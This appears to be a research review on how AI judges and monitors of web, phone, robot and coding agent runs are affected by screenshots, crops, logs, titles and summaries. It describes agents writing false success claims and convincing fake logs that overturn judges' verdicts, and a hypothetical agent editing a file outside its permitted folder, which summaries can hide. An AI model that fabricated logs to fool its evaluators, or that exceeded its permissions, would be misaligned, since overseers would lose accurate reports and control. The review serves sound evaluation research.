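A judge rarely sees a whole run at full size, so someone has to decide how many frames to send, how large to make them, and whether to crop them. Researchers have tested these choices on runs by web agents, phone agents and robots. Unlike most experiments that turn text into images, these tests ask a judge for a verdict and compare it with a recorded outcome, usually a human label. Because phone screens and robot workspaces are already visual, the results are more useful for choosing crops and sizes than for deciding how to draw abstract behavior, such as tool calls, as colors or bars.

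### What the human labels are based on

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares the verdicts of model judges with expert labels on 1,302 web agent runs. The agents ran on four models and attempted tasks such as making an offer on a used phone, and six experts labeled the runs as successes or failures. Precision is the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. If 10 runs succeeded and a judge accepts 12 runs, including 9 of those 10, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%.

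The weakness of this method is that the experts also saw a rendering. They saw screenshots with a mark on the element the agent had used, plus the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and could check the website itself when the screenshots weren't enough. Nine graduate students labeled MobileJudgeBench, the set of 931 phone runs in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They watched a video made from the screenshots and could step through the run. The students could miss a setting that changed without any visible sign, and a judge that found the change in the text would then be marked wrong. The method therefore favors judges that see roughly what the people saw.

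The students who labeled the phone runs also disagreed fairly often, with pairs agreeing 88.4% of the time. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was right about 94% of the time. They discussed disagreements before settling on a label, so the final labels should be more accurate than that. The best judge matched 90.9% of the final labels, but some of its apparent errors may still be mistakes in the labels.

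Programmed checks don't depend on pictures, but they can also be wrong. The official rules for the web tasks accepted only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it.

### Screenshots and accessibility trees

An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the elements on a screen, such as buttons, links and text fields. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini judge with a screenshot of the final page, its accessibility tree, both, or neither. The judge also received the agent's actions and stated reasoning in every case. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall for the 1,106 runs in the test set.

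| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 191 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 200 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 201 |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 218 |

The judge had higher precision with the screenshot and higher recall with the tree. With both, it had lower precision but higher recall than with the screenshot alone. The researchers took the lower precision as a sign that extra information distracts the judge, but a difference of ten wrong verdicts out of 1,106 could easily be chance. The tree seems mainly to have made the judge more lenient. With the tree, it accepted about 55 more runs than with the screenshot, about 32 of which were failures.

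Other judges showed only part of this pattern. Recall was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the tree for all four models tested both ways. But precision was less than a point higher with the screenshot for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL, and it was higher with the tree for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

GPT-4o mini judged almost as well without seeing the final page, so it must have relied heavily on the agent's account. Relying on that account fails when the agent misreads the page. In one run, the task was to open the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and a judge without the screenshot accepted the claim.

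The effect was much larger when the judge had to decide whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, which is the closest question here to whether the 40-call run broke its permissions. GPT-4o mini flagged 51 of the 72 runs with real side effects when it saw the tree, but only 23 when it saw the screenshot. Only about 7% of its flags were correct with either format, so showing the last page as a screenshot instead of a tree cut the total number of flagged runs from roughly 710 to 350 without improving accuracy. GPT-4o caught about 90% of the real side effects with either format.

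### How many screenshots, and how large

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* used a simple judge that reads the phone agent's actions alongside evenly spaced screenshots. It compares four settings with the same pixel limit, equal to three full-size screenshots. The table shows the judge's accuracy with two models, both since superseded.

| Maximum number of screenshots | Longest side, in pixels | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
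|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,400 | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| 48 | 600 | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| 192 | 300 | 82.5% | 86.7% |

Accuracy was similar with limits of 12 and 48 screenshots, but 3 to 4 points lower with a limit of 192 very small ones. The drop was probably due to unreadable text rather than the number of pictures. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, and for nearly all the others, raising the limit to 192 added no pictures and only made the existing ones smaller. A line of text 48 pixels high on the phone is 12 pixels high in the third setting and 6 in the fourth.

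The settings also used equal pixel totals only for long runs. A run with 20 screenshots uses three screens' worth of pixels in the 12-screenshot setting, but only 1.25 in the 48-screenshot setting and 0.31 in the last setting. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the best trade-off for runs with hundreds of steps, where an evaluator would have to choose between seeing more steps and being able to read them.

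A further test limited the GPT-5-mini judge to eight small screenshots. When they were evenly spaced, the judge was right 89.6% of the time, more often than with three full-size screenshots, even though the eight small ones together contain only a sixth as many pixels. Showing more moments helped this judge more than showing fine detail, as long as the text stayed readable.

The researchers also tried choosing the eight screenshots around informative events, such as typing or switching apps. Accuracy was 89.3%, almost the same as with even spacing. The two methods produced different verdicts on 57 of the 931 runs (6.1%), with even spacing right on 30 and event-based selection right on 27. Some of these differences are ordinary inconsistency. When GPT-5-mini judged the same 100 runs three times with identical input, its verdict varied on six, so any two repeats disagreed on 4% of runs on average.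 That leaves only about 2 percentage points attributable to the choice of screenshots.

### The final screenshot or the whole run

The same study tested the simple judge with only the final screenshot. The table compares this setup with one using up to 48 screenshots, and with a method adapted from AgentRewardBench that combines the final screenshot, a list of screen elements and a written summary of the steps.

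| Model | Final screenshot | Final screenshot, elements and step summary | Up to 48 screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 82.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 87.2% | 86.0% |

Seeing the whole run raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. One reason is that an agent can finish a task and then move to another screen, so the last screenshot no longer shows the success. The researchers examined 48 runs that at least four of the five methods taken from other benchmarks got wrong when using GPT-5-mini. The most common cause, in 12 of the 48, was relying too much on the last screenshot and missing earlier evidence of success.

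For three of the four models, the final screenshot with text worked about as well as 48 screenshots. A judge apparently needs to know what happened earlier in the run, but text can sometimes provide that information instead of screenshots. The methods also used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

Interface trees, the phone equivalent of accessibility trees, made little difference. Adding them to three full-size screenshots raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.4. When GPT-5-mini also had the agent's stated reasoning, adding the trees raised its accuracy by 1.2 points.

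The tree had little effect on accuracy in either benchmark. In AgentRewardBench, trees raised recall by up to 8 points, but GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy on the web runs was about 82% with the tree and 83% with the screenshot. The tree could still have made phone judges more lenient, as it did web judges, if it led them to accept more successful runs and about as many more failed ones. It may also have added less for the phone judges in this comparison, because they saw three screenshots while the web judges saw only the final page.

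The choice of model also matters. Across six methods and five models, accuracy on the phone runs ranged from 76% to 91%. The choice of method accounted for 49% of the variation and the choice of model for 21%, but the method's share was this large mainly because of the two weakest methods. One used only the final screenshot and its tree, and the other checked sub-goals in a sliding window of screenshots. Without them, the method accounted for 11% and the model for 49%. An evaluator who avoids those two methods may therefore gain more from a better model than from a more elaborate presentation.

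Marking the agent's taps with red dots had no obvious benefit. The method that used dots scored 90.6% with GPT-5-mini and 80.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while the simple judge scored 90.8% and 85.7%. The two methods also differed in their instructions and in the number and size of screenshots, so the effect of the dots alone is unknown.

### How WebJudge selects screenshots

Long web runs can exceed 100 screenshots, too many for some judges to handle at once. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, which selects screenshots in three steps:

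1. A model lists the key points in the task. If the user wants a restaurant in a certain area with a certain rating, the location and the rating are key points.
2. A model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
3. A model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

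The researchers compared WebJudge with a judge that sees only the final screenshot and one that sees every screenshot, using runs by six web agents on 300 tasks. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with human labels. OpenAI's Operator, one of the six agents, produced especially long runs.

| Screenshots shown | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, Operator | o4-mini, average | o4-mini, Operator |
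|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final one only | 79.4 | 71.7 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| All | 73.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| Selected by WebJudge | 83.6 | 81.8 | 85.7 | 83.7 |

The two simpler judges' agreement fell sharply on longer Operator runs, but WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. A version with a small model trained to select the screenshots averaged 87.0% agreement. The judge that saw every screenshot also read the agent's final reply, which often contained false claims, and it didn't see the list of actions. Having too many screenshots is therefore not the only reason for its low agreement.

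On the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge with GPT-4o had a precision of 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier model judge, which used the same version of GPT-4o with an accessibility tree. With o4-mini, WebJudge's precision rose to 82.0%, but it rejected so many real successes that its estimates of the agents' success rates were less accurate.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports that WebJudge was less accurate than the simple judge on phone runs, at 87.6% versus 90.8%, when both used GPT-5-mini. WebJudge also used 20 times as many tokens, because it sends every screenshot to the model separately. Its accuracy and precision imply that it accepted about 84% of the successful runs, while the simple judge accepted 95%. Most phone runs were short enough to show in full, so selecting screenshots had little benefit and may have removed useful evidence. WebJudge's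 strict rules for web tasks could also explain its lower accuracy.

Selecting steps by relevance can also hide permission violations. In its first step, WebJudge instructs the model not to infer anything that the task doesn't state. If the task for the 40-call run said only "repair the failing test", and the permission rule appeared elsewhere, staying inside the folder would not be a key point. WebJudge might then drop the edit to the neighboring settings file, in which case selecting by relevance could do worse than picking steps at random.

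### Cropping robot recordings

Part of each picture can also be irrelevant. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. For some attempts, a person who was with the robot recorded the outcome or a simulator checked it, so these labels depend less on pictures than the labels for web and phone runs do. Thirteen vision-language models judged the attempts. The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

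The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but they were close to chance when it depended on physical contact. On one source that involved assembling small parts, the 13 judges averaged 0.52 and the best reached only 0.60. In a picture of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole.

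To test cropping, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the task instruction and four frames from each attempt, but not the outcome. The model drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. The software cropped recordings from fixed cameras to that rectangle and left those from moving cameras whole. Gemini 3 Flash then judged the attempt with the same instructions and number of frames as before. The table gives the results for seven of the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures, and for all 13 together.

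| Source | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated robot tasks) | 58 | 26 | +10.7 points |
| RoboArena (tests at several laboratories) | 12 | 5 | +7.0 |
| RH20T (robots under remote control) | 41 | 27 | +4.6 |
| REASSEMBLE (assembly of small parts) | 12 | 9 | +2.3 |
| RoboMeterSim (simulated robot tasks) | 25 | 31 | −2.0 |
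| BDV2Fail (household scenes) | 5 | 9 | −4.0 |
| PhAIL (moving items between bins) | 3 | 9 | −4.5 |
| All 13 | 223 | 160 | +2.3 |

Cropping changed about 18% of verdicts, correcting 223 and introducing 160 new errors, a net gain of only 3% of all attempts. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0015), so cropping probably helped overall. It didn't solve the contact problem, since balanced accuracy on the assembly source rose only to 0.59.

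The results for single sources are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60 on uncropped RH20T recordings in the main comparison and 0.655 in the cropping experiment, which used settings meant to make its answers more repeatable. That difference is larger than the gain from cropping the RH20T recordings.

A crop can also remove what the judge needs. In half of the BDV2Fail failures, the robot acted on the wrong object. If the rectangle contained only the object that moved, the judge may not have seen the one the robot should have moved. The rectangle only needs to show whether the task was done, so it can also leave out side effects. If a robot put a cup on a shelf and knocked over a glass outside the rectangle, a judge who saw only the crop would miss the damage, just as cropping the 40-call run to its last ten steps hides the stray calls.

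To test why cropping helped, the researchers used Gemini's rectangles with another judge, Gemma-4-31B-it. That judge averaged 0.768 on full frames and 0.787 on crops. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle gave 0.784, and enlarging the crop to the original frame size gave 0.774. Removing the surroundings therefore seems to have mattered more than magnifying the important part, though the differences are small.

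The benefit also depended on which model judged and which model drew the rectangles. On SimplerEnv, the same rectangles that gave Gemini its 10.7-point gain gave Gemma no gain. On a set of tabletop tasks, Gemma's balanced accuracy fell from 0.842 to 0.727 with rectangles it drew itself and rose slightly, to 0.849, with rectangles drawn by Gemini.

Showing more camera views does not always help either. In one attempt to pick up grapes, one camera made the grapes look as if they were in the gripper, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma saw all three views and answered "success". The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object created the same illusion, but here the other two views gave Gemma the evidence to detect it. Based on an informal reading of Gemma's reasoning, the researchers describe a general tendency to assume success when the evidence is unclear.

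### What happens between the frames

A judge can also miss an event that happens between two frames. If frames are *d* seconds apart and an event lasts *t* seconds, with *t* less than *d*, the chance that a frame shows it is *t*/*d*. With one frame every five seconds, a half-second error message has a 10% chance of appearing in a frame. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) warns that widely spaced frames can miss brief errors or late completion, especially in longer robot episodes.

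When a task has exact rules, a program can check every frame in place of a judge. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this with AI-generated videos, not real agent runs. In one task, a video model has to show a route through a maze without crossing walls or altering the maze. A program that traced the path frame by frame matched human labels on 96% to 100% of the videos, depending on the video model. The navigation tasks had no such program, so a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge was used, and it matched human labels 22% to 88% of the time. Because the tasks differed, this doesn't show how the judge would have done on the mazes.

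Newer models catch most violations in generated video, but they differ in how many they miss and how often they raise false alarms. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) asked several models whether generated videos showed solid objects passing through each other. Claude Opus 5.5 found 91% of the violations that human annotators had identified, and 78% of its reports were correct. GPT-6 Astra found 81%, and 92% of its reports were correct. Two open models found less than 60%.

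Inspecting individual frames can also make a judge stricter than a person. In *Co-Director* (2026), a model's ratings of generated videos agreed with human ratings less on visual quality than on other criteria. The researchers attribute this to brief glitches, which the model penalizes but people watching at normal speed barely notice. If the same applies to agent runs, a person watching a replay and a model reading its frames could disagree about a brief fault.

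A line drawn along the agent's path stays visible after the movement is over, but it can help a judge only if it matches what happened. If a moving marker cuts through a wall while the line goes around it, a judge that follows the line could accept a failed attempt. The same could happen with a diagram of the 40-call run if a model drew the agent's route between folders from memory and left out the visit at call 27. A program that draws the route from the log would avoid that mistake, as long as the log is correct.

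## Experiments on titles, accompanying logs and written summaries

Judges of web and phone agent runs usually read text along with the screenshots, and may rely on it heavily. A title or log entry can change how a judge interprets a picture. A written summary goes further by replacing the record.

### Slanted chart titles

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, showed 104 people two charts, each with one of two titles that were accurate but slanted in opposite directions. One chart showed how many Syrian refugees various countries had accepted, both as a number and as a share of each country's population. The United States ranked third by number but last by share, so one title emphasized the number and the other the share. The second chart showed the US defense budget rising in constant dollars but falling as a percentage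 of the economy.

Participants wrote down each chart's main message without looking at the chart. Of the 208 answers, 101 took a side, and 77 of those matched the slant of the title. A third of the participants couldn't remember either title, although many of them had already given a title's content as the chart's main message. Participants called the information neutral in 83% of cases, often because it consisted of statistics.

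The slant of the title had no significant effect on opinions about refugees or defense spending. A reviewer seeing an agent's run for the first time has no long-held opinion about it, so a title might change their verdict more easily than it would change a political opinion, but the study did not test this. The study also had no version without a title, so it could compare the effects of the two titles with each other but not with the chart alone.

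*Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (2019), by the same researchers, tested larger mismatches on 200 people. Half saw a chart that showed the data described in the title in pale gray and highlighted the opposing data. The other half saw a chart that left out the data described in the title. The table shows what people recalled as the main message.

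| Recalled message | Title's data in gray | Title's data missing |
|---|---|---|
| General topic only | 53% | 47% |
| Matched the title | 34% | 32% |
| Matched the chart | 14% | 21% |

Even when the chart contained none of the data in the title, people called the title appropriate in 60% of responses. They noticed a problem most often with the budget chart. 28% called it biased when the title's data were missing, and 13% did when the data were in gray. The chart still had some influence on what people recalled. Among those whose title emphasized the rising budget and whose chart emphasized the falling one, 22 recalled a decrease and 13 an increase. Georgia Tech describes later work in which people also often reached the conclusions that titles and annotations suggested.

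A timeline of the 40-call run has the same two red cells whether it is titled "Failing test repaired" or "Two calls outside the permitted folder". Judging by these studies, many reviewers would remember the run by its title, and few would consider the title slanted.

### Misleading captions

In *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues tested whether models can recognize a misleading caption. They assembled 3,015 pairs of charts and captions. Only the caption's reasoning was faulty in 793 pairs, only the chart's design in 1,110, both in 501, and neither in 611. Reasoning errors include picking a convenient time period and treating a correlation as a cause. The researchers gave eight models descriptions of seven reasoning errors and seven design errors, and asked them to identify which applied.

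The table shows the results for five of the models, all since superseded. The first two columns are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Caption errors only | Design errors only | Sound pairs passed as sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.69 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.67 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 8% |
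| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 73% |

All eight models did better on design errors than on reasoning errors. The sources may explain part of that gap, because the captions with reasoning errors came from social media posts about COVID-19, while many of the badly designed charts came from a Reddit forum that collects such charts.

F1 scores varied even more by type of error. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 on captions that inferred a cause from a correlation, 0.48 on cherry-picking and 0.04 on captions that misread the chart. No model scored above 0.10 on misreadings, which are probably the closest of these errors to a false statement about an agent's run. F1 also falls when an error is rare, so these low scores don't necessarily mean that the models missed nearly every case.

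Most models also reported errors in most of the error-free pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the fewest false alarms, but it missed far more of the real errors. Giving a model a list of possible errors may encourage it to report one, so a judge without such a list might raise fewer false alarms and miss more real errors.

### Logs that contradict the frames

An ordinary judge isn't looking for errors in the text and may take a log entry as evidence, but a status of "success" often means only that a program ran without crashing. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) tested judges of AI-generated video by showing them the same frames with different logs. Each of the 109 clips was supposed to show two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it, but in 59 the second event never happened. The table gives the share of these failures that each judge accepted. GPT-5.5 was shown only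 34 of them, and Claude Opus 5 only 10.

| Judge | No log | Log with a false success | Same log, told to use only the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

False logs also led judges to reject correct clips. When the log named a different event, Qwen3-VL-32B's acceptance of these clips fell from 82% to zero, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell only from 98% to 90%.

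Xu suggests that a log matters most when the judge is unsure from the frames alone. If a log multiplies the judge's odds of accepting by 50, a 10% chance of accepting becomes 85%, but a 0.1% chance becomes only about 5%. Consistent with this, a false report of success had little effect on verdicts about real videos that clearly showed a different action. Many failed agent runs are near misses like the mug clip, so the larger effect may be more relevant.

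*Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, October 2026) found that strong models do not simply ignore a false log, although the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 might suggest that they do. Zhao and Yang showed three models up to 12 frames from each of 240 segments of robot recordings and asked whether the robot was moving toward its goal or away from it. Human annotators had labeled half of the segments as progress and half as lost progress. The models judged each segment with no log, with a log entry indicating progress, with one indicating lost progress, and with a neutral entry of similar length.

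Judges could sometimes guess the label without following the motion, because 97 of the 120 segments of progress came from the start of an episode, compared with 3 of the other segments. Zhao and Yang therefore also played the frames in reverse. Their main analysis covers segments of lost progress that a judge labeled "away" in the original order and "toward" in reverse. The table gives the share of these correct "away" verdicts that changed to "toward" under each condition.

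| Judge | Segments | False claim of progress | Neutral entry | Frames alone, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 23% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 35% | 0% | 5% |

The false claim changed verdicts more often than the neutral entry did, by 10, 19 and 35 percentage points for the three judges. False claims of lost progress had a larger effect on segments of real progress, about 13, 38 and 56 points. Each judge had a different set of segments, so these figures don't rank the judges fairly. On the 56 segments of lost progress that all three judges got right in both directions, the effect was 2 points for Gemini, 16 for Qwen and 21 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

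It isn't clear why GPT-6.1 Sol followed the log when GPT-5.5 had not. Zhao and Yang ran their judges with low image detail and little or no reasoning, and the direction of a robot's progress may be harder to see than whether someone drinks from a mug. Whatever the cause, evaluators can't assume that a newer model will ignore a false log.

Zhao and Yang also simulated an agent that learns to write convincing logs. For each task, another model wrote eight false claims that the robot had finished. The researchers kept the first claim that changed a judge's verdict and counted it only if it did so again. The false claims overturned 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts, while unrelated log entries chosen the same way overturned 7. Gemini changed 6 of 63 verdicts with the false claims and 8 with the unrelated entries.

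A related experiment used web agents instead of video. As Zhao and Yang describe it, Khalifa and colleagues rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions and observations unchanged. When the new reasoning claimed progress that had not happened, model judges accepted more failed runs.

### Warnings and separate evidence

Warning AI judges that the log might be inaccurate can help. When Zhao and Yang gave GPT-6.1 Sol this warning, the false claim of progress changed 1 of the 91 verdicts instead of 32. Across all segments where the agent lost progress and the log was false, the warning raised accuracy from 73% to 91% for Gemini and from 58% to 81% for Qwen.

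The warning also made the judges respond less to correct entries. On the same segments, a correct entry raised Gemini's accuracy by 12 points without the warning but lowered it by 2 points with the warning. This may not be a real loss, because the entries stated the answer without giving the judge any new facts about the robot. In Xu's experiment, however, the open models still accepted 41% to 63% of the failures when told to use only the frames.

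Another approach is to have the model look at the picture before it reads the text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired unusual images with false text. GPT-5.1, since superseded, scored 7.9% when given both together. When it described the image in one step and weighed the description against the text in another, it scored 63.7% if it saw the text while describing the image and 84.2% if it did not. The difference suggests that the false text had distorted the description itself. The best arrangement varied, though, and seeing the text helped some models.

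Xu proposes withholding the text from the judge when the text can't settle the question. The judge gets only the frames for a question about the video and only the log for a question about the process. Xu tested this in a simulated repair loop, in which a system regenerated each of 36 failed clips until the judge accepted it. With a log that contained just the plan and a success status, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 72% of the failures immediately, so the loop could repair at most 28%. With frames alone, it accepted 14%, and the loop repaired the other 86%. Accuracy on questions about the process dropped little, staying between 89% and 100% with the log alone.

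Separating the evidence is harder when judging a coding agent, because the log is often the only record of what it did. An evaluator could still separate the entries that software recorded from the agent's own claims. For the 40-call run, the evaluator could determine whether the agent kept to its folder from the file paths in the tool calls, but not from its closing message.

Even log entries recorded by software can pass on another judge's mistakes. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 25% of the failed clips with the plain log, and 69% when Xu added the smaller model's verdict to the log as the result of a check.

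### Distortion in written summaries

A judge who has only a summary can't compare it with the record. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to measure how often the summaries broadened the conclusions. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out a quantity, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action.

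Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, 65 did, rising to 80 when the prompt explicitly asked it to avoid inaccuracies. In a separate comparison on full articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as expert summaries. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the study included none released after early 2025.

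This measure is strict because it counts a change from "improved" to "improves" even if the change misleads nobody. The researchers did not check whether the broader conclusions were justified. The same change could matter more in a summary of an agent's run. "The agent made 38 of 40 calls inside its folder" might become "the agent works inside its folder", which hides both violations.

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that 26% of model-written summaries changed the tone of the text and 10% put too much emphasis on its early part. Most of the models were small, and the best known, GPT-3.5-turbo, was superseded long ago.

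An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of the changes. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarized product reviews, 7.9% of its summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were more negative. The average tone barely moved, although 16% of the summaries differed in tone from the review. Asking for an unbiased summary made little difference. The share of reviews whose tone Llama-3-8B changed went from 14.5% to 15.2%.

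Summaries that change the tone of their source can affect readers' decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review. But the researchers had chosen examples with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive, so a typical summary would probably have a much smaller effect. If summaries make the tone more positive about as often as more negative, their effects on decisions could also largely cancel out.

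Summaries may also omit rare events. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews give fake reviews too much weight, because fake reviews resemble one another and the summaries favor recurring themes. If summaries of logs also favor recurring events, a summary of the 40-call run is more likely to include its 21 file reads than its single edit outside the folder.

A summary of the steps can still be enough to decide whether a task succeeded, as it was for most of the models that judged phone runs. But those models did not have to look for permission violations, which a summary could easily omit.

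### Two accurate summaries of the 40-call run

A summary of the 40-call run could open with the finished task:

> The agent repaired the failing test, and all tests passed at call 40. It made 38 of its 40 calls inside the billing folder. It also read a settings file in a neighboring folder at call 12 and edited it at call 27.

It could also open with the two violations:

> The agent twice broke the rule against touching anything outside the billing folder. It read a settings file in a neighboring folder at call 12 and edited that file at call 27. It made its other 38 calls inside the billing folder, and all tests passed at call 40.

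Both summaries are accurate and mention the same calls. A judge who knows the rule and reads to the end should reject the run either way. But the first summary never mentions the rule, and "38 of its 40 calls" makes the agent seem mostly compliant. If one judge in five reads only the first sentence and the rest read everything, 20% will accept the run when given the first summary, and none will when given the second.

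Each sentence in both summaries is accurate. The slant comes from the order of the facts, the choice of comparison and the mention of the rule. In a shorter summary, it also comes from what the writer leaves out. If a summary has room for only two calls, 703 of the 780 possible pairs (90%) include neither violation, and the summary could describe any of those pairs accurately.

No order of facts in a summary is completely neutral, because something has to come first. An evaluator can at least use the same order for every run, such as violations and then the outcome, so that differences in order don't give one agent an advantage. Showing each order to half of the judges would reveal how much it affects their verdicts.

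### Links from claims to log entries

If each claim links to its log entry, a judge can check it. The judge can spot an invented claim, because no entry supports it, and can correct one that is too broad. For a claim that all tests passed, the entry for call 40 shows which tests the agent ran. The entry for call 27 shows what the agent changed in the settings file, which neither summary explains.

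Links don't help with a violation that the summary leaves out, since there is no claim to link. They also don't change the order of the summary's sentences or its choice of comparison. No single entry can support a claim about the whole run, such as 38 calls staying inside the folder, so the judge needs a count of all 40 calls. If the linked entry is itself wrong, like the one in the pizza order or the smaller model's mistaken verdicts in Xu's logs, the link can seem to confirm the error.

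Judges also have to open the links and think about what they find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a checklist with links, and it did not help people catch more wrong answers.

Software could reduce omissions by marking every log entry that the summary does not cite. In the 40-call run, a summary that cites only call 40 would leave 39 entries marked, 37 of them harmless. A program that lists every call outside the permitted folder would narrow these to the two that matter, but someone has to give it that rule first.
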